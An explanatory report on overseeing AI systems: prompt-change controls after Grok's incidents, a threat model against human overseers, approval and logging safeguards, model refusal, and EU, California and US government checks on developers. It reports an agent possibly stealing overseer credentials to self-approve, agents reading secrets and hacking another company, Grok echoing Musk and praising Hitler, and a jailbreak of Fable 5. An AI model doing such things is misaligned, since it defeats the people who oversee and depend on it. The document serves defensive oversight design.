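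Grok failed again less than two months after xAI promised these remedies. In the days after July 4, it praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025). In the letter, 16 members of Congress from both parties asked Musk which tests xAI runs before an update, whether it had followed a different process in May and July, whether there had been any warning signs, and which of the additional checks promised in May it had put in place. They requested written answers by August 11.

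### Gaps in the published prompts

The July failure also tested the first remedy. Willison's collection *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* records that on July 10 he read the published prompts and guessed that the cause was a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Two days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Those words didn't appear in the published history, so an outsider who trusted it was examining the wrong lines. The public record also didn't show whether a reviewer at xAI had approved the missing lines or they had gone live without review.

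xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison urged it to have the software publish each prompt automatically when it went live, which would also have removed the temptation to leave something out.

Publishing the prompts worked better a few days later. Grok 4, released on July 9, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts in response and published the changes, so anyone could read the new instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of Musk's beliefs.

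In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its system prompts. It listed no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Even with gaps, xAI was more open than most of its rivals, but that may no longer be true. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated tracker page, showed in May 2026 that the last update was six months old. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. The tracker is a weak source, and Willison may have overlooked xAI, but both are consistent with xAI having stopped maintaining its published prompts.

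xAI did publish the complete source code of its coding agent in July 2026, including the system prompt, after users discovered that the agent was uploading their files to xAI's servers. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* describes this as an attempt to rebuild trust. The code arrived as a single version with no history, as Willison noted. Readers can therefore see what the agent's instructions were on that day, but not who had changed them or when.

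Even a complete record of the prompts would not show every change operators can make to a system. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training, but a change in the search results Grok was reading could also explain it. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about those other controls.

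The system prompt matters for safety as well as politics. In its December 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards against dangerous requests and uses one to tell its models not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit these prompts unnoticed can weaken both protections.

Organisations can also let a control lapse without telling anyone. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that this happened to the review of edits at xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. A company that relies on reviews should have an alarm that goes off when they stop.

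### Oversight as a target

According to xAI, its own staff made the February and May changes. Outsiders may want the same access, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two academic partners examined how outsiders might get it. In their threat model, the researchers considered how someone could impersonate another person, alter data, hide an action, read secrets, block access or gain extra rights at each link between users, the AI system, overseers and superiors.

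The table applies five of the attacks to the refund company. The defences come from Ditz and colleagues.

| Attack | At the refund company | Defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A fake email gets a reviewer to type her password into a copy of the login page | Training, encryption, software that detects intruders | A stolen login looks like the reviewer's own work |
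| Bribery | A fraud ring pays an engineer to raise the payment limit | Rules on conflicts of interest, anti-bribery training | The engineer can lie on the disclosure form |
| Coercion | Someone threatens a reviewer's family unless she approves certain claims | A confidential way to report threats, and a plan for handling them | She may be too frightened to use it |
| Overload | An attacker floods the panel's network until reviewers can't open it | Traffic monitoring and filtering | Fake claims sent through the ordinary website pass the filter |
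| Tampered display | An intruder changes the amount on the reviewer's screen from €5,000 to €50 | Encryption, openness about the software's components, simulated attacks | An intruder inside the panel's own software can alter data after decryption |

Attackers can overload human reviewers as well as networks. If a fraud ring sent 300 strange but harmless claims a day, the agent might flag all of them, and 800 cases a day would reach reviewers who can handle 540. A fraudulent claim could then wait in the backlog until the agent's decision took effect without review.

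The intruder may be the AI system itself. Ditz and colleagues warn that an agent could use its tools to find an overseer's credentials and then approve its own actions. The approval log would look normal, since every approval would carry a reviewer's name. This worry is no longer only theoretical, because OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets during the July 2026 incident.

Ditz and colleagues examined an abstract system and described their defences as a minimum. They didn't measure how well any of the defences work. They advise companies to estimate how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do. The refund company should probably address impersonation first, because stealing a password takes little effort and can be done from anywhere.

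### Access limits and how they fail

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. A refund reviewer can decide the cases in her queue but can't change the payment limit, and an engineer who edits the system prompt can't issue a payment. But access tends to accumulate. Someone who moves from reviewing to the settings team may keep her old rights, and after a few moves one account can do nearly everything.

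Some rights also let people do more than their names suggest. The engineer who can't pay anybody but can edit the prompt could use it to tell the agent to approve every claim from one address, and collect the money there. So when the company decides who may edit the prompt, it should consider what each person could get the agent to do.

Separation of duties means that no one person can propose, approve and carry out the same change. xAI's review of prompt changes was meant to work roughly this way, but it could be bypassed. The server that loads the prompt can enforce the rule by rejecting any version without an approver's digital signature. A separate program can also compare the live prompt with the approved one every five minutes and, if they differ, raise an alarm before the agent has handled more than about 35 requests.

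Small organisations may not have enough people for this. Ditz and colleagues point out that in a small clinic, the medical director and the business director may be the same person. A rule enforced by software can fail in a similar way if one person controls two accounts.

Operators need a faster route in an emergency, so many companies keep an emergency account with wide powers that a person on duty can unlock for, say, an hour. The software alerts colleagues at once and records what the person does, and someone else reviews it the next day. At 417 requests an hour, a bad change made this way could still affect hundreds of customers before anyone looks at it. Ending the access doesn't undo the change, so the setting should return to its old value unless a second person confirms the new one.

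Emergency access becomes useless as a safeguard once people use it for convenience. If staff unlock the emergency account twice a year, a colleague will read the record carefully. If they unlock it 40 times a month and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 20 hours a month, and the reviewer will soon start skimming. The company should count the uses and find out why the ordinary route is too slow.

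Stopping the agent should never require a second approval, but restarting it or raising a limit can wait until two people approve. A disgruntled employee could still halt refunds for an hour, but the company can recover from that more easily than from 400 wrong payments.

Rotation moves people between jobs, so that a successor sees work the previous person kept to himself. An engineer who has put a private exception in the prompt for a friend's shop has to explain it or remove it before he leaves. Banks make some employees take long holidays for the same reason. Rotation doesn't prevent a single theft, and the successor may accept a strange rule because it has always been done that way. The company also loses experience with each move.

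### What a second approver adds

Two-person approval is the best known of these controls, and its value depends on whether the second person actually reads the change. Assume that each approver misses a bad change 30% of the time. If both read every change and their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

30% × 30% = 9%

But the second approver can see that a colleague has already signed, and she has her own work to do. If she simply agrees in 60% of cases and reads the change in the other 40%, the share becomes

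30% × (60% + 40% × 30%) = 21.6%

Out of 100 bad changes, the first approver misses 30. The second approves 18 of those without reading them, then reads the other 12 and misses about four. About 22 bad changes get through, so the second approver catches only about a quarter of those the first one missed.

| Second approver | Bad changes that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Reads every change | 9% |
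| Simply agrees in 20% of cases | 13% |
| Simply agrees in 60% of cases | 22% |
| Always agrees | 30% |

Training both approvers until each misses only 20% of bad changes would cut the share that gets past both to 14%. Reducing automatic agreement from 60% to 20% helps about as much and would probably cost less. The company can hide the first approver's verdict until the second has entered her own, and pick the second approver at random so that two friends don't always sign for each other. It can also add a seeded test, as it does with the reviewers.

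As with a second reviewer, a second approver helps less if both approvers rely on the same misleading description. An engineer might label a change "clarify postmark wording" when it also removes the rule for couriers. Both approvers should see the exact changes to the text, along with the test results.

A second approver also slows down good changes. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, two working independently will block almost 10%. The company can require two approvers only for changes to the prompt, the payment limits and the access rights, and let one person correct a typo in a help page.

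The arithmetic also applies only if bad changes are accidents. An engineer who wants to cheat will wait until a careless approver is on duty, or offer her a share of the gains. Two approvers who report to different managers are harder to corrupt together than two whose bonuses depend on the same manager.

### Logs that show tampering

If prevention fails, the company needs to know who did what. An administrator who can edit an ordinary log file can delete the line that mentions him. A hash, which is a short code computed from a text by a fixed formula, makes such edits visible. Changing a single letter in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same code.

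In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the formula. Suppose the first entry records that an engineer raised the payment limit to €500 at 9:00, and the second that she restored it to €200 at 9:20. If she later changes "€500" to "€250", the first hash no longer matches the first entry. If she replaces that hash too, the second hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

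Someone with full control of the log file could insert a false entry and recalculate every hash so that the chain is still consistent. They could also delete the last few entries, since a shorter chain is still valid. The company can detect both changes by sending the latest hash each evening to someone outside the team, such as its accountants. If the chain no longer includes that hash, someone has altered the log.

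The hash chain covers only changes that were logged. If an administrator raises the limit to €5,000 directly in the database at 10:00 and restores it at 10:40, the agent handles about 278 requests under a limit that doesn't appear in the log. When a colleague switches off a filter at 11:00, the software links that entry to the one from 9:20, and every hash is still correct.

Grok's published prompts had the same weakness. Git, the software behind GitHub, links versions with hashes, so anyone who keeps a copy can tell if xAI rewrites an old version. This did not help in July, because the lines that xAI blamed had never been in the published files. The hashes also don't prove that the dates are real. Willison had an AI agent arrange Anthropic's old prompts as a Git history to make them easy to compare, using invented dates that he openly called fake.

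To find unlogged actions, the company needs records from a source other than the log. If the payment tool stores the limit in force with each payment, its records of the 278 requests will show €5,000 where the log implies €200. To hide the change, the administrator would have to alter that tool as well. He can't alter the bank's statement, where any payment above €500 would be suspicious. Comparing the live settings with the log once an hour is a weaker check, because an administrator who knows when it runs can restore the settings beforehand.

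A log also can't show who was using an account. If an intruder uses a reviewer's stolen password, the log will record his actions under her name. Requiring a physical security key to log in makes this less likely, but it doesn't help when a reviewer is threatened into using her own key.

### An owner who can overrule everyone

After the May incident, a journalist asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk. Grok replied that this was unlikely because Musk wouldn't need to act in secret, according to VentureBeat. The reply isn't evidence of what happened, since a model can't see who edits its prompt, and xAI didn't say who had made the change. But an owner or chief executive can get most changes made openly, and access limits mainly restrain the people below them.

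Defences against impersonation stop somebody who pretends to be the boss, but they do not limit the actual boss. The threat model also includes an external advisory board, which can send guidelines but has no rights in the system.

Suppose the refund company's chief executive wants more cash at the end of the quarter, so he tells the settings team to make the agent refuse every claim above €100 until then. Both approvers know the refusals are wrong but sign because they fear for their jobs. Each approver's miss rate for this change is 100%, so the two-person rule doesn't stop it, though it does produce two witnesses and a log entry.

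Before the company had an agent, he would have needed about 112 people to carry out the order, and some of them would have objected, leaked it or quietly ignored it. Now he only has to add one sentence to the agent's instructions, and the agent won't leak the order to the press.

An owner has the right to make many decisions his staff dislike. For example, he can shorten the return period for future purchases, and employees who blocked that would be abusing their own access. The controls should therefore let him overrule them but make it hard to do so in secret. The software could require his own name and a reason for each override, and send both to every board member. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) argues that measurable limits set in advance prevent improvised decisions under pressure. An owner can still break such a limit, but only by going against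 a rule he has already agreed to.

Staff need a way to report what they see. Under xAI's framework, employees can anonymously report that the company isn't following it, and xAI promises to protect them from retaliation. How much this protects anyone depends on who reads the reports. If a change has two approvers, an anonymous complaint about it narrows the suspects to two people. If the owner also controls the board, reports and override notices may not get past the board, and only someone he can't dismiss, such as an auditor required by law, is in a position to act on them.

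An owner can influence a model without giving an order. According to xAI, Grok 4 identified xAI as its developer and searched for what the company or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. In that account, nobody had told the model to do this, so there was no change to approve or override to log. Only a test that asked the model about controversial topics and examined its searches could have revealed the fault.

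### Whether the model should refuse

If an agent can replace 112 people who might have objected, its developers can try to make the agent object. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to refuse to help anyone gain or use power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are hiding what they do.

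Under the same document, Claude may object by voicing disagreement or declining to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself to other machines, or resist shutdown or retraining. If somebody has stolen the model or is bypassing Anthropic's official processes for training and overseeing it, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its editions from late 2025, ranks instructions by their source. Fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and no system message, developer or user can override them. OpenAI's own system messages rank below these rules, so in principle an employee who secretly edited ChatGPT's prompt couldn't authorise the model to break one. The Model Spec also tells models not to pursue goals such as avoiding shutdown, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. Both companies therefore allow a model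 to refuse but forbid it to actively resist. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of who is acting legitimately, while OpenAI relies more on the ranking.

A model may not follow either document. Grok's behaviour suggests how much training matters. In May it followed the altered prompt, but in several replies it also claimed to have been instructed to treat "white genocide" as real. Such disclosures may alert users, but chatbots can also give false accounts of their instructions. After the July failure, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into racism. Willison quotes him approvingly, though nobody in that exchange had tested the claim. It is plausible that a better trained model would have ignored the instruction.

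But operators also need to be able to correct a model that is wrong, and a model with mistaken values will regard some good corrections as bad ones. An attacker could also exploit a model's readiness to refuse corrections. If a customer told the refund agent that an intruder had written its latest instructions, a suspicious agent might reject the settings team's correction of the postmark fault.

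Refusals would often be mistaken even if the model judged well. If one order in 1,000 is illegitimate, and the model refuses 90% of illegitimate orders and 1% of legitimate ones, then out of 1,000 orders it would wrongly refuse about ten and rightly refuse about one. More than nine refusals in ten would be errors. That is tolerable if the agent only stops and asks another person, but it would be dangerous if the agent locked its operators out or secretly carried out a different plan. This is a good reason to distinguish declining from resisting, as both companies do, although even declining can do harm if the system is a hospital alarm.

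The model also has to recognise that an order is illegitimate. An order to help falsify an election is easy to recognise, but "Refuse claims above €100 until the end of the month" looks like any other refund policy, and the model can't see the chief executive's motive or the staff who object. Its refusal can add protection against flagrant abuses, but consumer law should be left to somebody who can read the company's contracts and ask questions.

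A person who controls the weights can train a model to stop refusing, and neither company wants its models to resist that. Training takes longer than editing a prompt and usually needs several specialists, which gives people time to object. A company that rents its model can't retrain it freely, so the provider's rules bind its chief executive too. He can still use the router to switch to a more obedient model, so the settings team should need two approvals to change the router. The software should also report any refusal by the agent to the compliance officer as well as to whoever gave the order, because otherwise the chief executive may be the only person who knows about it.

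## Checks from outside the organisation

The refund company's chief executive can dismiss everyone who reviews his changes, and if he controls the board, he can ignore the board too. Auditors, regulators and courts are harder for him to remove. But they can also make mistakes, take bribes or serve private interests, so they need checking as well.

### Who checks the checkers

At the refund company, reviewers check the agent and managers test the reviewers. An auditor might examine the managers, and a regulator might license the auditor. Either this chain of checkers never ends, which philosophers call a regress, or it stops at someone whom nobody checks.

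*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics (2007), opens with two ancient views of the problem. The Roman author Juvenal suggested that there was no point in having wives guarded, because the guards couldn't be trusted either. If he was right, no system of checks can work. Plato thought it absurd that the rulers of his ideal city should need oversight. Hurwicz had helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. Such rules need enforcers, who also have interests of their own.

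In practice, institutions manage without a perfect last guardian, and each way of doing so depends on an assumption.

| Answer to the regress | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers check one another | A court can overrule a regulator, and a legislature can cut the regulator's budget | They don't collude, and each can act without the others' permission |
| Rivals watch one another | A competitor reports a fault in the company's agent | The rival gains more from true reports than from false ones |
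| Public records | Anyone can read a log of changes to the system prompt | The record is complete and somebody reads it |
| Courts | A customer sues over a refusal | She has the right to sue, can get the evidence and wins in time for it to matter |

Extra checkers, like a second approver inside a company, help only if they have their own evidence. If an auditor, a consumer group and a newspaper all rely on the same set of cases, and the refund company has removed the faulty ones, all three will miss the fault.

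More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of three checkers wrongly reports a fault in one sound system out of 20, a sound system has a 14% chance of at least one false report. That is tolerable if a report only starts an investigation, but it would be a serious nuisance if any of the three could shut the system down. The power to stop a system therefore needs tighter rules than the power to expose a fault, which many people can safely have.

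Somebody can also test the checkers. The economist David Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) that an employer can keep a monitor honest by secretly asking workers to shirk now and then and paying the monitor for catching them. Companies do much the same when they plant errors to test their reviewers. This reduces the layers of checkers needed, but it still relies on the person who plants the errors to be honest and keep the secret.

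### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The high-risk list does not include refund decisions, so the duties would probably not apply to the refund company, even though its agent affects thousands of customers a day.

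Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Providers must make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a particular system needs is open to dispute.

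Under Article 26, the deployer appoints the overseers, who must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They can be the deployer's own employees, because the law doesn't require an overseer from outside the organisation. The deployer also has to monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

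Article 14 also has a rule for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera in a station matches a passer-by to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to the Act's introductory notes. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Those authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove the safeguard where a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom.

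These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

Critics object that the oversight duty is hard to test. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure the share they do catch. Providers of most systems on the list assess their own compliance. A hiring tool with a reject button, a manual with a page on automation bias and a two-hour training course would have the same paperwork whether recruiters caught 5% of its errors or 90%. This is why Walter and the opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for the law to require evidence that overseers can do the job.

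A single required catch rate wouldn't suit both a hospital and a bank, which is a fair reason to leave the number out of the law. But the Act uses the word "effectively", and breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A regulator could therefore ask a deployer for the results of its seeded tests and take it into account if there are none. It won't be clear before 2028 whether regulators will do this.

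### Outside checks on AI developers

The refund company rents its model, so its safety depends partly on a developer whose laboratory it can't inspect. Several governments and companies have recently promised outside checks on such developers.

California passed two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which review AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend remedies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, requires a state agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027.

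The order also asks for expert recommendations by November 16, 2026 on four possible changes to state law. California could require large developers to have verification organisations on site for periodic audits. It could have outsiders verify the safety documents developers must file. It could widen the list of incidents developers must report. It could also require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and have a verification organisation keep testing whether it works.

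Governor Newsom's order doesn't itself require anyone to install a kill switch (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, 2026). Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom as saying that the phrase "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". He is right, and the experts he appointed five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026) will have to define the term before anyone can test a switch. For example, a verifier could time how long a provider takes to cut off every customer, but that test wouldn't cover copies running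 on other people's machines.

The US House bill that Ted Lieu's office described would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain, and pay for, a way to shut those systems down. It is still a proposal, so it has no legal force.

Companies have also made voluntary promises. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators in its laboratory, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On September 29, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

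| Check | Who pays | What the checker can see | What it can compel | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies pay for their own assessments, and taxpayers fund the regulators | Documents, logs and, in limited cases, source code | Corrections, withdrawal from the market, fines | Oversight duties start in December 2027 |
| California's verification organisations | The order leaves this open | The models and systems they review | Nothing directly, since they make recommendations | Criteria due by May 2027 |
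| California's registered auditors | Presumably whoever hires them | Presumably what the client provides | Nothing directly | Registry work due by December 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement with each laboratory | The laboratory's work, on terms it accepts | Nothing in law | Pledged |
| White House accord | Presumably the companies | What each company shows its auditor | Nothing in law | Signed |

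Embedded evaluators could learn the most, because they could watch a laboratory work instead of reading its reports. But a laboratory that hosts them voluntarily can end the arrangement, so their access is also the easiest to lose. An evaluator who expects this may soften a criticism to keep their access. A law requiring the access, which California is considering, would remove much of that pressure.

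### Why it matters who pays

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offer unusually good evidence on how to pay auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in an experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In one randomly chosen group, factories couldn't choose their auditor, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other staff repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

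Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of this came from the payment and how much from the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so a dishonest AI auditor would be harder to expose.

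Repeated measurements also help with the problem of who checks the checkers. Suppose a second team rechecks 10% of an auditor's reports, chosen at random. An auditor who falsifies 20 reports has an 88% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.9²⁰). The second team does a tenth of the auditor's work, and a third team could check the second team's work with a tenth of that. Nobody checks the last team, but it does little work, and its members have little to gain from taking bribes about reports that somebody else chose at random.

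California could borrow this design. Developers could pay into a common fund, the state could assign a verification organisation to each developer, and a second organisation could repeat a random share of the tests. Developers would object that assigned outsiders might leak their secrets or lack the skill to judge an unusual model. Both objections are reasonable, but the state could meet them by certifying only organisations that are secure and expert enough, and by letting a developer reject one assigned organisation for a stated reason.

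### Dependence on what companies disclose

Regulators can't investigate an incident that nobody has reported. The public learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face because the company disclosed it, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to find and announce it. *State of California* mentions agents that worked to hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

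California's existing law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Because the deadline runs from discovery, if an agent begins an intrusion on March 1 and the company discovers it on May 30, the company can report it as late as June 14, 105 days after the intrusion began.

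The definition of an incident also limits what the state learns. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe also counts. Agents that steal passwords from another company without hurting anyone may fall outside the definition. In its order, California therefore asks the experts to consider a wider range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones. The state would receive more reports under a wider definition, but the developer wouldn't discover incidents any sooner.

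### What whistleblowers can add

Employees often know about a problem before regulators do, and they can report it even if their managers decide not to. An engineer at the refund company might see the chief executive's instruction to refuse every claim above €100 on the day it takes effect. A customer would see only her own refusal, and an auditor might not visit for months.

SB 53 protects employees of AI developers from retaliation for reporting a serious danger to the public, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to have a channel for anonymous reports. An engineer who works on something else and comes across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts, and a dangerous decision about an AI system may be legal. In Europe, the EU's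 whistleblower directive will protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Whistleblowers with legal protection can win back a job or some money after a long lawsuit, but other companies may still avoid hiring them. Whistleblowing also depends on someone noticing the problem. It works best for deliberate misconduct that several people have to know about, such as a hidden instruction, and much less well for an intrusion by agents that no staff have detected.

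### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Outside authorities may also be wrong, or act for reasons they don't disclose. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. According to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known time the United States had used export controls to regulate a particular advanced model.

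Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly tells the White House of concerns about Fable 5's safeguards |
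| June 12 | Officials urge Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic receives an order from the Commerce Department and disables both models for everybody |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
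| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use the models, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it complied by cutting off access for everyone worldwide.

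#### What led to the order

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, says Jassy's phone call set off the whole chain of events.

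Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason to want the models on sale. That makes its warning more credible than one from a competitor. Amazon also seems to have been responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to the Politico account in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

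Senior officials spent about 24 hours on the matter. Amodei joined three calls with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and argued that the bypass was narrow. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and that an official described the export controls as a last resort after hours of begging. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

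Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models on the same tasks, and eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

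The company that ran these tests has a great deal of money at stake, but the government hasn't published any technical evidence against them. Both sides could be right about the point they stress. The bypass was real, since Anthropic went on to train a new filter that blocks it in more than 99% of cases. But the model may have revealed nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. In that case, the shutdown did little to reduce the danger, because the other models stayed available. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

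#### What review there was

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications. He also said that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses models' risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see which assessment supported the order, though CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12.

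Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are common in the semiconductor trade but that this one's breadth was unprecedented. The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet applied to citizens of every foreign country.

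That essay and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) both distinguish a model's weights from access to the running model. Sending the weights abroad would plainly be exporting technology. But a customer who types a question never receives the weights, and export law has traditionally not covered the use of American software over the internet. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the law to such use, which suggests its members thought the law didn't already cover it.

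The law on export controls exempts the department from most of the usual rules on judicial review (section 4821, on govinfo). In an earlier case, *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a federal appeals court held that Congress had, in effect, made the department's actions under this law unreviewable by judges. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian developers, sued anyway, complaining that it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its work, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki (2026), *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

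Courts can restrain the government where the law lets them. In a separate dispute, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism and without a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That ruling doesn't prove that the June order had the same motive, but it makes the lack of review more worrying, because the same administration had already misused a security power against the same company.

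The review that did take place was mostly informal and late. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter, and lawyers criticised it. About five weeks after the order, when the models were already back, the committee questioned Kessler, and members of both parties objected to the government's approach. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

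The order affected other companies too. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, but warned that this shouldn't become the long-term default. An executive order of June 2 had asked for a voluntary system in which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would happen if a company declined, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has the tools to limit the spread of their models, which may make it hard for developers to treat the system as voluntary.

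### Who should hold the switch

There is a good case for letting a government stop a dangerous model quickly. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, a company that earns money from it has a reason to hope the reports are exaggerated. A government can see intelligence that the company can't, and it can act against every provider in its territory. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, whereas Anthropic's models were offline within hours of the letter. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

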